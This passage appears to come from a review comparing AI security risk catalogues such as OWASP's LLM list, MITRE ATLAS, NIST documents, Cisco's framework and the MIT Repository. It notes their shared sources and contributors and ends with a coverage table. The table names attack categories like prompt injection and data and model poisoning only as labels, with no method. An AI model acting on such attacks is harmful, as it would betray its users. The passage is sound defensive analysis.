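Catalogues can cite the same documents and still disagree on what the risks are. Cisco and Shen's group each found the existing documents inadequate and wrote a new one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did the same after complaining that at least 74 taxonomies already exist. That figure comes from the Repository, where 74 documents met the selection criteria. Two of them contained no distinct framework, but the search missed an unknown number of others. The true total is probably higher, although many of these frameworks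 deal with society at large and don't compete with a security list.

Where the security catalogues agree, it is partly because they share sources. ATLAS and Cisco's framework both use the names "Cost Harvesting" and "LLM Data Leakage", and Cisco also uses "Insecure Output Handling", OWASP's name from 2023. Chang and colleagues analysed ATLAS and the OWASP lists before presenting their own framework, which unsurprisingly contains most of the same risks.

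The catalogues also have contributors in common. People from NIST, Cisco, Microsoft and Zenity reviewed OWASP's agentic list, and Microsoft and Zenity also contributed to ATLAS. This overlap is normal in standards work and probably improves the documents, but it means that five catalogues listing the same risk may reflect only one or two independent judgements that the risk is real.

Catalogues that draw on the same sources can also omit the same risks. The missing protection against dishonest providers may be an example, since providers and their business partners help write many of these documents, though Zhou and colleagues' findings don't show why it is missing. A better test of convergence would compare catalogues that different people built from different sources. Nguyen and colleagues came close to this when they sorted developers' posts, and their categories, such as incompatible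 software and deployment errors, look rather unlike OWASP's.

### The OWASP ten in the catalogues

The last table matches each OWASP entry to the five catalogues by comparing names and definitions. "Yes" means a catalogue has a separate item covering most of the entry, "part" means it covers only some of the entry, and "broad" means the entry falls inside a much wider category. If only "yes" counts, Cisco's framework covers nine of the ten entries and the Repository covers two. If any match counts, the Repository also covers nine.

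| OWASP entry, 2026 | MITRE ATLAS | NIST Generative AI Profile | NIST attack taxonomy | Cisco | MIT Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Yes | Broad | Yes | Yes | Broad |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Part | Broad | Part | Yes | Part |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Broad |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Yes | Broad | Yes | Yes | Broad |
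| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Yes | Broad | Yes | Yes | Broad |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Part | Broad | Part | Part | Broad |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Part | Broad | No | Yes | Broad |
| Included in the catalogue but not on the OWASP list | Attackers' preparations, such as reconnaissance, and their movement through a network | Bias, environmental impacts, intellectual property, help with weapons | Evasion of models that classify images or other data | Sensor spoofing, surveillance, hate speech and other harmful content | Job losses, concentration of power, welfare of AI systems |
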